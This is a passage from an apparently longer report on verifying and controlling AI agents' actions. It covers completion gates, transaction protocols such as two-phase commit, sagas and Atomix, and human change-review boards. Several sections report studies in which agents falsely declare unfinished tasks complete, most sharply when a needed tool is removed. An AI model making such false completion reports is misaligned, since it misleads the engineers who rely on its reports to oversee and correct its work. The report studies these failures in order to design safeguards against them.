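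The researchers then worked out what the results would have been under other ways of deciding, using the same runs plus 56 deletion tasks, 16 of which failed.

| Basis for accepting | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Good copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors from the calls or the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
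| A model judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The transcript judge was safe only because it accepted so few claims, and it accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the service once worked well for copies but missed more than half of the failed deletions. The sites update at different times, so a single check may happen before all of them have changed.

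With the contracts enforced, the gate admitted 109 of 112 copying runs, and no later observation contradicted any of them. The other three ended as "unverified". Half of the runs included a deliberate delay that made the deadline impossible to meet, so they could succeed only late, and the record still showed the missed deadline. Even without the delay, 29 of 56 runs needed a second try or a further check. For the two models with direct billing, the gate added 5–17% to model spending, not counting the cost of the storage service and the checking program.

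The later observations used the same condition as the gate, so they show that the accepted results lasted but don't test whether the condition was right. The contract checked the copied file's size in bytes but not its contents, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed. Orzechowski and colleagues assumed that agents make honest mistakes and didn't test agents that try to get around the check.

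Li and colleagues found false reports when no harness gave the agent the grading criterion. In one of their additional tests, a same-day comparison, giving agents the exact condition and deadline cut missed copies from 23 of 56 to 8, but the agents still declared six of those eight complete. Sharing the condition helps an agent do the work, but the workflow still needs to check the result separately.

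### When a gate stops good work

A badly designed gate can cause more failures than the false claims it is meant to stop. Wang, Wang and Wu gave eight models scheduling and customer-support tasks and required certain replies to end with one of four status markers, ranging from "needs information" to "completed". The harness ended the session if a required marker was missing. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the 576 runs before the work was finished, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%.

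The models completed 40.8% of the tasks under this rule and 53.8% under the ordinary rule, which ends a run after a reply without a tool call. The gap does not isolate the effect of the gate, because only the runs under the first rule had to follow the marker instructions. Two models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that ended because of a missing marker, and one model did better with markers than without.

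A third design used the harness's records to check whether the task was finished and, if it wasn't, sent the agent a message to continue. It reached 81.1% when the message allowed the agent to fill in missing details with default values. With a different message it reached 40.8%, no better than the marker rule, so the message sent after a refusal can matter as much as the check itself.

Strict formatting rules can also cause accurate reports to be rejected. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra put its markers inside extra formatting, and the parser rejected all of them. Once the researchers removed the formatting, every report made during the work was correct, but only 48.1% of those made after the work was finished were correct. The wrong ones gave an earlier stage, so a harness that waited for this model to declare completion would often keep it working on a finished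 task.

The marker rule's basic mistake was to end the run when documentation was missing. ECT instead tells the agent what is missing from an incomplete certificate. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a gate that "fails closed", meaning that weak evidence blocks acceptance. Blocking acceptance doesn't require the harness to abandon the work.

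### An accepted way to stop unfinished

If an agent can stop only by reporting completion, as in Copilot CLI's autopilot mode, one that cannot finish its task must either keep spending money or make a false claim. An experiment by Wang, Wang and Wu suggests that the pressure to make the false claim may be strong. They took away the tool needed for the last step of a task and told the model that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. None of the four markers the models could use meant "blocked" or "waiting for someone else", so some models may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do.

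Several current designs have a separate ending for such cases. Claude Code's evaluator can declare a condition impossible. Codex can mark a goal "unmet" when something outside its control blocks the work, or "budget_limited" when it runs out of tokens. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* includes an instruction for the agent to run the changed code, or to say "unverified" if it can't. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish a run that has used up its attempts, after which somebody has to look at the work, from one in which the checker couldn't reach a verdict and needs repair.

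Reporting a block has to be easy, because otherwise a false claim of success remains the easier choice. The agent should only have to record what it finished, what stopped it and who could remove the obstacle, not produce the evidence that completion requires. A manager who treats every "blocked" report as a failure discourages these reports, even if the software makes them easy to file.

But an agent could also give up at the first difficulty. In Liu's test with 288 faulty records, the comparison critic classified 36 cases as stuck when the agent could still have made progress. ECT therefore uses a separate rule to decide whether the agent can still make progress, since failing the completion check doesn't show that the task is impossible. The completion contracts allow up to three rounds of recovery within 120 seconds before a run ends as "unverified".

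### Writing a condition that can fail

A gate enforces only its written condition, which often covers less than its writer intended. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined a catalogue of agent workflows by damaging finished work and counting how often the gates still accepted it. They found 47 gates that could pass because the thing they were supposed to check was missing, all in code that had already passed review. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations that looked like those on its list of known references, so it never examined an invented case from an unfamiliar source.

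A gate can also fail because the agent supplies the value the gate checks against. If the billing agent writes down how many customers it emailed and the gate compares the delivery log with that number, an agent that missed half the customers will pass. The number has to come from a source the agent can't write to.

After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no false acceptances among 209 damaged pieces of work. When they tested the same gates on new kinds of damage, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. Catching every known fault is therefore weak evidence that a gate will catch new ones. Retries add to the risk. If a gate accepts 23.3% of bad work and an agent submits three independent bad attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.767³, or about 55%.

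A model judge can cover requirements that are hard to express as a test, provided that it doesn't replace the tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that adding a model judge to a fixed test can't increase false acceptances if work must pass both, because everything accepted has still passed the test. But the judge can also refuse good work, as the transcript judge did with 20 of 33 good copies.

Anthropic advises users of Claude Code's goal command to name one measurable end state, how the agent should prove it, and anything that must not change along the way, such as the other test files. OpenAI likewise wants "done" defined before Codex starts. Its migration example requires the new version to pass its tests and the old version to remain available as a fallback.

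### A gate for the billing task

For the billing task, an engineer could write four conditions before the agent starts. The agent could read the conditions but not change them or the programs that check them.

| Claim | Condition | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The fix is in service | The live software includes the fix, and the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code | Ask the live service for its version and run the test on both versions |
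| The live table is migrated | The new columns exist, the old ones are gone, and no earlier customer record is missing | Query the live database with read-only access |
| The affected customers have the email | Each customer on a list that the harness made has received exactly one message | Read the mail provider's delivery log every hour until the next morning |
| The double charging has stopped | No customer who changes plan is charged twice | Examine the next billing run |

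Running the new test on the old code helps catch a test that always passes. The harness should also reject an empty customer list, since any claim about "every customer on the list" is true when the list is empty. It should check the delivery log repeatedly because a message may bounce hours after the mail provider accepts it.

If the agent had migrated the rehearsal copy by mistake, the second check would find the old columns in the live table and send the agent back with that reason. If 12 of 400 emails bounced, more attempts probably wouldn't help. The agent could report that 388 customers had received the message and that someone needed to find new addresses for the other 12. The last condition can't pass until the next billing run, so an honest agent would report it as "unverified" and the engineer would keep the ticket open until then.

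If the email quotes the wrong refund, however, the gate acts too late, because 388 customers will already have received it.

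## What does two-phase commit offer, and where does the comparison fail?

The refund email needs a control that acts before the email is sent. Database engineers have had such a control for their own changes since the 1970s, called two-phase commit, which makes several databases apply a change together or not at all. A coordinating program orders the change only after every database has confirmed that it is ready. Agent designers have borrowed a good deal from this procedure. It works well for changes that software can delay or reverse, but much less well for outside services and people.

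### Three databases and one decision

Suppose the billing company keeps customers, invoices and payments in three separate databases, and correcting a double charge means changing all three. If two changes go through and the third fails, the company's records are inconsistent. Database engineers group such changes into a transaction, which must take effect as a whole or not at all.

*Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) describes how this worked in R\*, an experimental IBM system. Each database makes its change provisionally, locks the affected records against other users and keeps a log it can use to undo the change. When the user asks to commit, four steps follow.

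1. The coordinator sends each database a "prepare" message, which asks whether it is willing to commit.
2. A willing database writes a "prepare" record to its log and forces the write, meaning that it does nothing more until the record is in storage that would survive a crash. Then it votes yes.
3. If all three vote yes, the coordinator forces a "commit" record to its own log. From that moment the transaction counts as committed, and the coordinator sends the decision to the databases.
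4. Each database forces its own "commit" record, sends an acknowledgement and makes its change final. After the third acknowledgement, the coordinator can forget the transaction.

| Step | Messages | Forced writes |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 3 | 0 |
| Vote | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | 3 | 1 |
| Acknowledgement | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

With n databases, the totals are 4n messages and 2n + 1 forced writes. Forced writes slow the transaction down, but they have to come before the messages. If a database voted yes before recording its vote and then crashed, it would restart with no record of the vote and undo its change, while the other two might commit theirs.

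Two-phase commit makes it easier to abort than to commit. Committing requires all three databases to vote yes, but a single no vote aborts the transaction, and the database that votes no can undo its change without waiting for a reply. A database that hasn't voted can also abort on its own if it loses contact with the coordinator. Once it has voted yes, it can neither commit nor abort by itself.

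In the basic protocol, however, aborting takes almost as many messages and forced writes as committing. If one of the three databases votes no, the abort still takes 10 messages and 6 forced writes. Mohan and colleagues reduced both numbers with a variant called presumed abort. If a database asks about a transaction that the coordinator has no record of, the coordinator answers "abort". According to a 2016 blog post on the paper, the coordinator can therefore forget an aborted transaction immediately, because any later question will still get the right answer. The databases no longer need to acknowledge an abort, and neither they nor the coordinator need to force a record of it. The abort in the example then takes 8 messages and 2 forced writes, while a commit still takes 12 and 7.

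Reading came to require less work too. A participant that has only read data is unaffected by whether the transaction commits, so it can release its locks during the first phase and skip the second. A 1986 database thus already had a form of asymmetric friction, and its designers introduced these optimizations purely to make it faster.

### Waiting for a lost coordinator

Voting yes can leave a database waiting for the outcome. Suppose all three databases vote yes and the coordinator then crashes. It may have recorded a commit and told the user, or it may have recorded nothing. A database that commits or aborts on its own could contradict the other two, so all three must wait and keep their records locked. In R\*, a recovery program keeps trying to reach the coordinator until it gets an answer.

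Engineers disagree about how far to go to avoid this. Mohan and colleagues argued that elaborate protections against rare failures weren't worth slowing every ordinary transaction. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) proposed replacing the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators, which can make progress as long as F + 1 are working, so three coordinators can survive the loss of one.

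Adding coordinators doesn't help if the missing answer has to come from a person. If an agent prepares the billing correction on Friday afternoon and the approver returns on Monday, the locks would stop the company from changing those customers' records all weekend. Releasing the locks avoids that, but the records may then change before Monday, and the approver would be approving a correction based on outdated data. Long tasks therefore tend to use looser methods.

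### Compensation instead of a promise

A saga is a long transaction split into smaller ones, each of which commits immediately. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. Each step T has a matching compensation C, and the whole plan is T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. In the billing task, T₁ might deploy the fix and T₂ might credit the affected accounts. C₂ would then withdraw the credits, and C₁ would restore the old software.

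No database has to hold its locks while a later step runs, so a saga can last for days. But everyone can see each step as soon as it commits, so a customer could spend the credit before the company withdraws it. Compensation also often costs something, such as a cancellation fee, and there is no useful C₃ if T₃ sends an email.

Try-confirm-cancel reduces this exposure by adding a reservation. In the "try" step, each service sets something aside, as a hotel does when it holds a room. If every reservation succeeds, the caller confirms them all; otherwise, it cancels them. This is closer to two-phase commit, because the hotel has promised to hold the room. But a hotel won't hold a room indefinitely, and every service has to offer all three operations.

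### Holding effects back in Atomix

Agents complicate all of these methods because most of the tools they call were not designed to take part in a transaction. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) puts a layer of software between the agent and its tools. An adapter, a short piece of code around each tool, records what a call reads, what it may change and whether the change is reversible.

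While an Atomix transaction is open, the agent calls its tools and the adapters record the effects in a list. Once every pending call has finished, the harness seals the transaction, and any later attempt to add to the list aborts it. The sealed transaction then waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. If another transaction has meanwhile changed something the agent read, Atomix aborts and the agent tries again with the new data. Otherwise, the transaction commits. This check would catch the correction that went out of date over the weekend, without locking the records.

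What happens to an effect in the meantime depends on its class:

- A reversible effect, such as a refundable hotel booking, happens immediately. If the transaction aborts, Atomix runs the compensation.
- A bufferable effect, such as a write to a local file, waits in a private holding area until the commit.
- An irreversible-gated effect, such as an email, doesn't leave the adapter before the commit. The agent receives a reply that the message is queued.

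The database researcher Jim Gray had already drawn a similar distinction in *The Transaction Concept* (1981), separating "real" actions, which nobody can undo, from those that a database can reverse. According to a summary of the paper, real actions should happen only after the transaction commits, and the device that performs one should record it and ignore any command to repeat it.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail customer service tasks, making tool calls fail at random. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no partial changes, duplicates or failed compensations behind. In a separate test, a workflow aborted 500 times with an email waiting to be sent, and they counted how many emails went out anyway. The results for Atomix and four of the alternatives follow.

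| Method | Clean success, no added failures (10 tasks) | 10% failure rate (30 tasks) | 30% failure rate (30 tasks) | Invalid emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga | 60% | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 50% | 27% | 0% | 500 |

At the 30% failure rate, the success rates of six of the seven alternatives fell to between 0% and 7%. The exception was checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow to a saved point and runs it again. It succeeded on 16 of 30 tasks, statistically indistinguishable from Atomix's 17, and the two also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs at the lower failure rate. They handle emails differently, however. Checkpoint replay repeats calls that had already reached the outside world, so it sent 40% of the emails that should have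 been held back.

Atomix's advantage comes mostly from handling calls that take effect but whose replies get lost. When the researchers injected only that failure, at a 10% rate, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 30% for agents without transactions. When they injected only duplicate deliveries, Atomix succeeded in 67% and agents without transactions in 73%. The results also show that a transaction layer can do little for a weak agent, since Atomix completed only six of ten tasks even when nothing went wrong.

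Atomix's zero in the last column depends on the developer having labelled the email tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled it as something other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Every method delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. Try-confirm-cancel also sent no invalid emails, though it took about 50 lines of code per tool, against 17 for Atomix. The researchers built the alternatives inside their own test harness, and commercial products might do better or worse.

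### Actions that have no undo

When an action can't be undone, a saga performs it anyway, and Atomix holds it back. The third option is to forbid it, as *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does in a set of agents that repair failing cloud services without human help. The system rejects any action it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

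STRATUS gives each state of the cloud service a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. Before a repair, it records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares the new score with the old one. If severity is no higher than before, the repair commits. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the most recent. In one example from the paper, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade but ends at 11, so the upgrade commits. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

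Undo made a large difference on a benchmark of 13 repair problems. STRATUS solved nine with both undo and retries, three when it could retry but not undo the previous attempt's changes, and two with only one attempt per problem. The full version took 812 seconds per problem on average, compared with 73 for the single attempt. These experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model, and 13 problems is a small sample. Still, a gap of six problems between retrying with and without undo is unlikely to be due to chance, and it supports the idea that agents explore better when they can return to a clean starting point.

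The commit rule is weaker than it looks, however. Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting level, but they assume that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is hard when an action reaches beyond the cloud platform. The proof also ignores the spike in the middle of a repair, when customers trying to use the service encounter the state at severity 30 even though other agents don't see it. And a lower score doesn't prove that the fault has gone. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved eight problems by restarting the failing components, which worked because the benchmark's artificial faults, unlike real configuration errors, didn't come back after a restart.

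STRATUS can undo its actions mechanically because cloud platforms keep a description of their intended state. Most of the billing task has no such record. In Chang and Geng's SagaLLM, a language model works out what to track and writes the compensations, work that engineers did by hand in older sagas. A separate validation agent checks each agent's output before it takes effect. In their travel example, it should detect that a cancelled flight makes the hotel booking useless. SagaLLM's approach covers more kinds of task, but the company would be relying on an untested compensation written by the same kind of system that made the mistake. I would rather rely on a recorded earlier state wherever one exists.

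Even a perfect copy of the earlier state may be unsafe to restore. *DART* (2026), which studies recovery in tool-using agents, concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient, because later work may depend on the step being undone. If the company restores yesterday's customer table after finance has sent invoices based on the new one, it also erases a day of legitimate changes. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that one agent task may touch files, a database and a web service, and no common mechanism can roll back all of them. It proposes attaching one transaction identifier to every call, so that the harness can find and reverse each write. It leaves open when the harness should roll back and when it should let the agent repair the damage.

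### Ready to commit, but wrong

A database votes yes if it can guarantee that the change will survive and won't break any of its rules. A $50 refund to a customer who is owed $15 usually meets both conditions. Two-phase commit was built for requests from software written and tested for the purpose, but an agent may make up a new request every time.

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) therefore adds a stage before the transaction begins. The system treats everything a model produces as a proposal, which a fixed program checks against written rules and the current state of the data. In the paper's example, a delayed flight forces a family to change its Thanksgiving plans. A model produces a tidy new schedule that uses off-peak driving times during rush hour and leaves out the trip to collect Grandma. An ordinary transaction system would store that schedule. Mnemosyne rejects it for both errors,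 because the drive is impossible in the time allowed and a commitment can't be silently dropped.

One of its rules forbids a repair from removing the evidence that prompted it, such as a failing test or an alert, unless the program confirms that the underlying condition is gone. In small trials, four language models submitted 80 proposals and none led to an invalid commit. The gate admitted 24 of the 40 proposals that the models made partway through a task, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. It reduced the number of transactions the system could process by 5.2–6.6%. However, a commit counts as invalid only if it breaks a written rule, so the $50 refund would still go through if nobody had written a rule about the size of refunds.

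The same problem arises when agents save notes for later use, because a database can store a false note perfectly. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a new memory only if its words appear in the cited source in the same order. In a test, it accepted all 60 supported memories and rejected all 179 altered ones, while the best alternative accepted 49 of the altered ones. The alterations were inserted negations, shuffled words and substitutions from outside the source, which a word-order rule is good at catching. The rule doesn't check whether the source is true. *MemTX* (2026), a separate system, links memory to action by holding irreversible actions until the beliefs behind them have passed through a staged approval process.

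Some judgements are hard to write as rules. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, built a data-analysis agent that works in cycles of exploring, executing and validating. It keeps the result of a cycle only if the code ran without errors, a model's review found no serious fault and a small second model's confidence suggested that the evidence supported the decision. Otherwise, it discards the attempt and tries again. On a benchmark of 104 tasks, this agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code, using the same underlying model, scored 64.0%. The agent took 22.8 coding steps per task, while Claude Code took 9.4.

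On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed attempts stay in the agent's workspace and memory. This fits the STRATUS result, and discarding failed attempts is probably the most useful database technique applied to agents so far. The confidence check is weaker than a database's yes vote, which is a guarantee, because a confidence score is only an estimate and a model can be confident and wrong. An estimate may be acceptable for a data analysis that someone will read before acting on it, but it is weak grounds for a deletion.

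### The email step

Suppose the company tries to run the email through two-phase commit, with the customer database, the payments database and the mail provider as the three participants. The coordinator sends its "prepare" messages. The two databases can vote yes, because each has recorded its change and locked the records. The mail provider can accept or refuse a message for sending, but it can't prepare one and guarantee delivery later. Mohammadi and colleagues note that mail servers and ordinary web services don't offer a prepare step, and that software above them can't supply it. Even a provider that offered one couldn't promise that the customer's own mail server would accept the message.

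A person makes an even less reliable participant. A database administrator who approves the migration at five o'clock may learn something at six that changes the decision, and should then be free to withdraw the approval, but two-phase commit doesn't let a participant withdraw a yes vote. The approval also doesn't stop customers from changing their plans overnight. However, the administrator can consider whether the migration is a good idea, which the database can't. A workflow that needs both that judgment and a guarantee that the database can commit has to request the administrator's approval as well as the database's vote.

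Keeping the email out of the vote and sending it last does work. Chen, Dong and colleagues' Cordon system allows a transaction to commit only if it is valid, its outside effects are still pending and its local changes can be rolled back. In the billing task, the agent would call the email tool 400 times, and the harness would store each message and reply that it was queued. If the migration failed, the harness would delete the queue and no customer would receive a message. If the migration passed its checks, the harness would commit the database changes and start sending the emails.

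From that point on, the all-or-nothing guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the connection fails during message 212. The first 211 customers have their emails, 188 don't, and the harness has no record of whether the remaining message went out. If the provider supports idempotency keys (labels that let it recognise a repeated request), the harness can safely resend that message. Without them, someone has to choose between possibly emailing the customer twice and possibly not emailing them at all. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and lists what went out and what failed. The damage here is small because the other customers can get their emails an hour later. If the task also included a bank transfer, somebody would have to decide in advance which irreversible action should go first.

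The queue also creates a new way to report unfinished work as finished. An agent that has received 400 "queued" replies could easily tell the engineer that it has emailed the customers, so the completion gate still has to check the delivery log.

None of this catches the wrong refund figure. If the agent calculated the refunds from the rehearsal copy, both databases can still commit, and the harness will then send 400 incorrect emails. Someone could notice the error beforehand, because the queue holds all 400 messages before any are sent. Atomix lets developers add their own check at that point, which could compare each refund with the payments database or hold the queue until a person has read a few of the messages.

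## Do change-advisory boards make changes safer?

Companies had people review changes to live systems long before they had AI agents. A change-advisory board (CAB) is a group from outside the delivery team that reviews changes before they go live, often at a regular meeting. Boards slow changes down, and little evidence shows that they make changes safer, though the evidence against them is also weaker than it first appears.

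### What a board does

Suppose the billing company's board meets on Thursdays. The engineer responsible for the migration submits a change request explaining what will change, when, whom it will affect, how the team tested it and how to reverse it. At the meeting, people from operations, security, finance and customer support question the engineer. Someone might ask when the team last restored a backup, or point out that finance sends its invoices on the night of the migration. The board then recommends going ahead, revising the plan or waiting, though formally a manager decides.

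Few companies could discuss every change this way. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running computer services, popularised dividing changes into three categories.

| Category | Who approves it | Example at the billing company |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nobody each time, because a manager has approved the whole routine in advance | Add a new employee to the billing system |
| Normal | A manager or colleague if the risk is low, the board if it is high | Migrate the live customer table |
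| Emergency | A few people at short notice, with most of the paperwork afterwards | Switch off plan changes while customers are being charged twice |

A board also helps to separate duties, which DORA, a research programme on software delivery at Google, describes as a common regulatory requirement. Someone other than the author has to approve each change, so that no individual controls the whole process. Auditors can then use the board's records as proof that somebody authorised the change. A colleague on the same team can also meet the requirement, so the requirement alone doesn't make a board necessary.

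Agents make it harder to judge whether a change's approver is independent of its author. If an agent writes a migration script and the engineer who assigned the task approves it, the approver is not the author, but the engineer wants the task finished and may know little about the script beyond what the agent reported. A second agent running on the same model would also formally count as a separate reviewer, but it could easily miss the same mistakes.

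### DORA's case against outside approval

DORA's advice on approvals comes from its 2019 *State of DevOps* report, which surveyed people who work with software. Respondents described how their organisation approved changes. They also reported how often their team released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the team recovered from failures and what share of its changes failed. The researchers looked for statistical relationships between the answers.

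Teams that needed approval from a board or an outside senior manager performed worse at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with lower failure rates. Its data instead supported the view that slow approval increases risk, because it leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often. DORA adds that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

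It recommends that a colleague review each change when the author submits it, with automated tests to catch errors early and monitoring to detect those that are missed. Companies that keep a traditional process can still improve it by explaining it better. Teams performed better when their members knew every step from "submitted" to "accepted" and were confident they could get through the process in a reasonable time. Agents would probably benefit from the same clarity, because an agent that knows what evidence a reviewer wants can collect it before asking for approval.

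### Why a survey can't settle the question

A survey can show that change-advisory boards and slow delivery occur together, but it can't show that one causes the other. That limitation hardly matters for speed. If a change is ready on Friday but has to wait for Thursday's board meeting, the board plainly delays it by six days.

Companies with frequent failures may be the ones that set up boards, so a survey could link boards to failures they didn't cause. DORA itself says that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding heavier approvals. For example, a board might cut a company's failure rate from 20% of changes to 15%, while a competitor with newer systems and no board has a rate of 10%. A survey of the two would associate the board with more failures, even though it had reduced them by a quarter. Regulation could create a similarly misleading link, since a bank may be required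 to have strict approvals and may also have more failures for an unrelated reason, such as decades-old software.

The failure rates in the survey were also imprecise. Respondents estimated their own team's rate by choosing from a list of ranges, the lowest of which was 0% to 15%, so a board that halved failures from 8% to 4% would not have changed the answer. Although the survey is good evidence that outside approval delays changes, it is therefore poor evidence that such approval doesn't prevent failures.

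### A million changes at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collected records of actual changes, which are more precise than people's estimates, from a sample of the firms it regulates. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) examines how those firms manage changes and what happens when the changes fail. The FCA analysed more than a million changes to live systems, according to the legal blog Fintech and Digital Assets (2021). The FCA says on its website that failed changes account for a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and the market.

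The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of changes in 2019 led to an incident, for a total of 13,767 incidents, 14% of which affected customers. Major changes failed 3.8% of the time and caused about 2,600 incidents. These figures imply roughly 860,000 changes, somewhat fewer than the million in the review, so the incident counts may not cover every change in the review. About 68,000 of the 860,000 changes, or 8%, were major, and they caused 19% of the incidents.

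Emergency changes failed 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than average. That is surprising if more review means fewer failures, because emergency changes usually get the least review beforehand. The FCA thought firms might be more alert to risk when making them. These changes may also be smaller, since the quickest repair is often to switch something off or restore the previous version.

Boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and at some firms the board had not rejected any changes, according to HSF Kramer (2021). Osborne Clarke, another law firm, calls this a tendency towards rubber-stamping. Most firms told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess and approve major changes. Osborne Clarke suspects they were overconfident, because the FCA's other findings don't seem to support that confidence.

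Boards may rubber-stamp changes because there are so many. The average firm made 35,000 changes in 2019, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. If 8% were major, that would be about 54 major changes a week. A board that discussed them all in a two-hour weekly meeting would have just over two minutes for each.

But a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless. Even a perfect board would approve most major changes, because most of them work. Teams may also fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting because they expect difficult questions. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful changes that the board stops. The table compares two imaginary boards that each consider 1,000 major changes and approve 920, of which 3.8% fail.

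| | Board that refuses at random | Board that refuses with good judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 920 | 920 |
| Approved changes that fail | 35 | 35 |
| Changes refused | 80 | 80 |
| Refused changes that would have failed | 3 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 8% | 53% |

The approval and failure rates the FCA found are consistent with either board. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to estimate what would have happened if the refused changes had gone ahead, and find out which proposals teams improved or dropped before the meeting.

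A board that never rejects a change is harder to defend. Unless it delays changes or asks for revisions, it can affect safety only by prompting people to prepare. That effect may not carry over to agents. An engineer who has to answer to the finance director has a good reason to rehearse a migration, but for an agent, the harness would have to require a log of the rehearsal.

One FCA finding supports formal oversight. Firms with longer-standing governance arrangements had higher rates of successful change, according to Regulation Tomorrow. This is also a correlation, and governance includes much more than a board. Firms that have kept the same arrangements for years may also have more stable systems and staff, which could explain the higher rates.

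### Boards as air traffic control

The FCA also suggested that approval rates might be high because boards provide "flight control" more than assurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. A board that can't judge a migration script can still notice that two teams plan to change the same database on the same night, much as air traffic controllers keep planes from colliding without inspecting their engines. If that is a board's main job, a 90% approval rate isn't alarming, but the board's approval isn't evidence that the script works.

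DORA would keep boards to coordinate teams, help improve the approval process and advise on business decisions, such as whether to release a product sooner at greater risk. Colleagues and automated checks would take over the detailed review.

This means sorting changes by risk instead of sending them all to the board. DORA warns that when every change follows the same process, people can't give enough attention to the ones that need it. It recommends identifying high-risk changes early and examining them more closely. In the billing task, a colleague and the automated tests could review the code fix, and the database administrator could review the migration script. The board would only need to decide which night to run the migration and whether the support desk was ready for replies to 400 emails.

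To check whether the sorting works, the company could record how long changes at each risk level wait for approval and how many fail. If low-risk changes wait a week and almost never fail, the wait is probably unnecessary. DORA also recommends making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies, which would remove the need for a separate route with fewer checks.

Peer review also has a weakness when AI writes the code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing code, though this is one person's impression. DORA's data come from 2019, when people wrote nearly all code and a reviewer could ask the author to explain a puzzling line. An agent can explain its code too, but its explanation may be as unreliable as its reports of finished work.

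### Amazon's "controlled friction"

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages within a week in March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that this outage led to 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million errors. Another outage lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

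The *Financial Times* saw a briefing note for a meeting about the outages, and Ars Technica carried the newspaper's report in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a large part of the business, and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. In a note obtained by CNBC and reported by Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

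The friction was supposed to last 90 days while Amazon developed longer-term safeguards. The Safety Mag, citing reports of internal guidance, says engineers working on the affected systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks. In this report's terms, Amazon required more authority, evidence and time before a state-changing action, but only for certain systems.

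Amazon disputes much of the coverage. It says the outages were unrelated, only one involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It specifically denies that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026).

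The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon denies that using AI triggers an extra approval, but its statement doesn't address the reported 90-day rules, which depend on the system a change affects. If both accounts are accurate, Amazon was right to base the rules on the system rather than on AI use. A fault at checkout does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote the code, and a rule aimed at AI would also give engineers a reason to hide their use of it.

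Another approval might not have prevented the one incident that involved AI. A senior engineer who trusted the same wiki could have approved the same mistake, whereas checking the advice against the live system might have exposed it. Amazon also says its systems allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have. The remedy for that is to limit how much one person's change can affect. Amazon gave a similar account of an earlier interruption to one of its cloud services, in December 2025, which it blamed on misconfigured access controls, not AI.

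By DORA's standards, the 90-day reset mixed good and bad practice. DORA warns against adding approvals in response to outages, because the delays lead to larger and riskier releases, but it recommends automated checks. Limiting the rules to critical systems also follows DORA's advice to treat changes differently according to risk.

The 90 days should have ended around June 2026, but Amazon doesn't appear to have published any figures on whether the rules reduced outages. Even a drop in outages over the summer would be weak evidence, because companies tend to add friction after an unusually bad period, and the next period is likely to be better whatever they do. Counting the extra reviews would not help much either. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) includes an October memo to Amazon's engineers that calls counts of code changes and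 reviews "deeply flawed" measures, mainly because they are disconnected from what matters. The memo describes long-term outcomes as a better measure, but one that is slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends.

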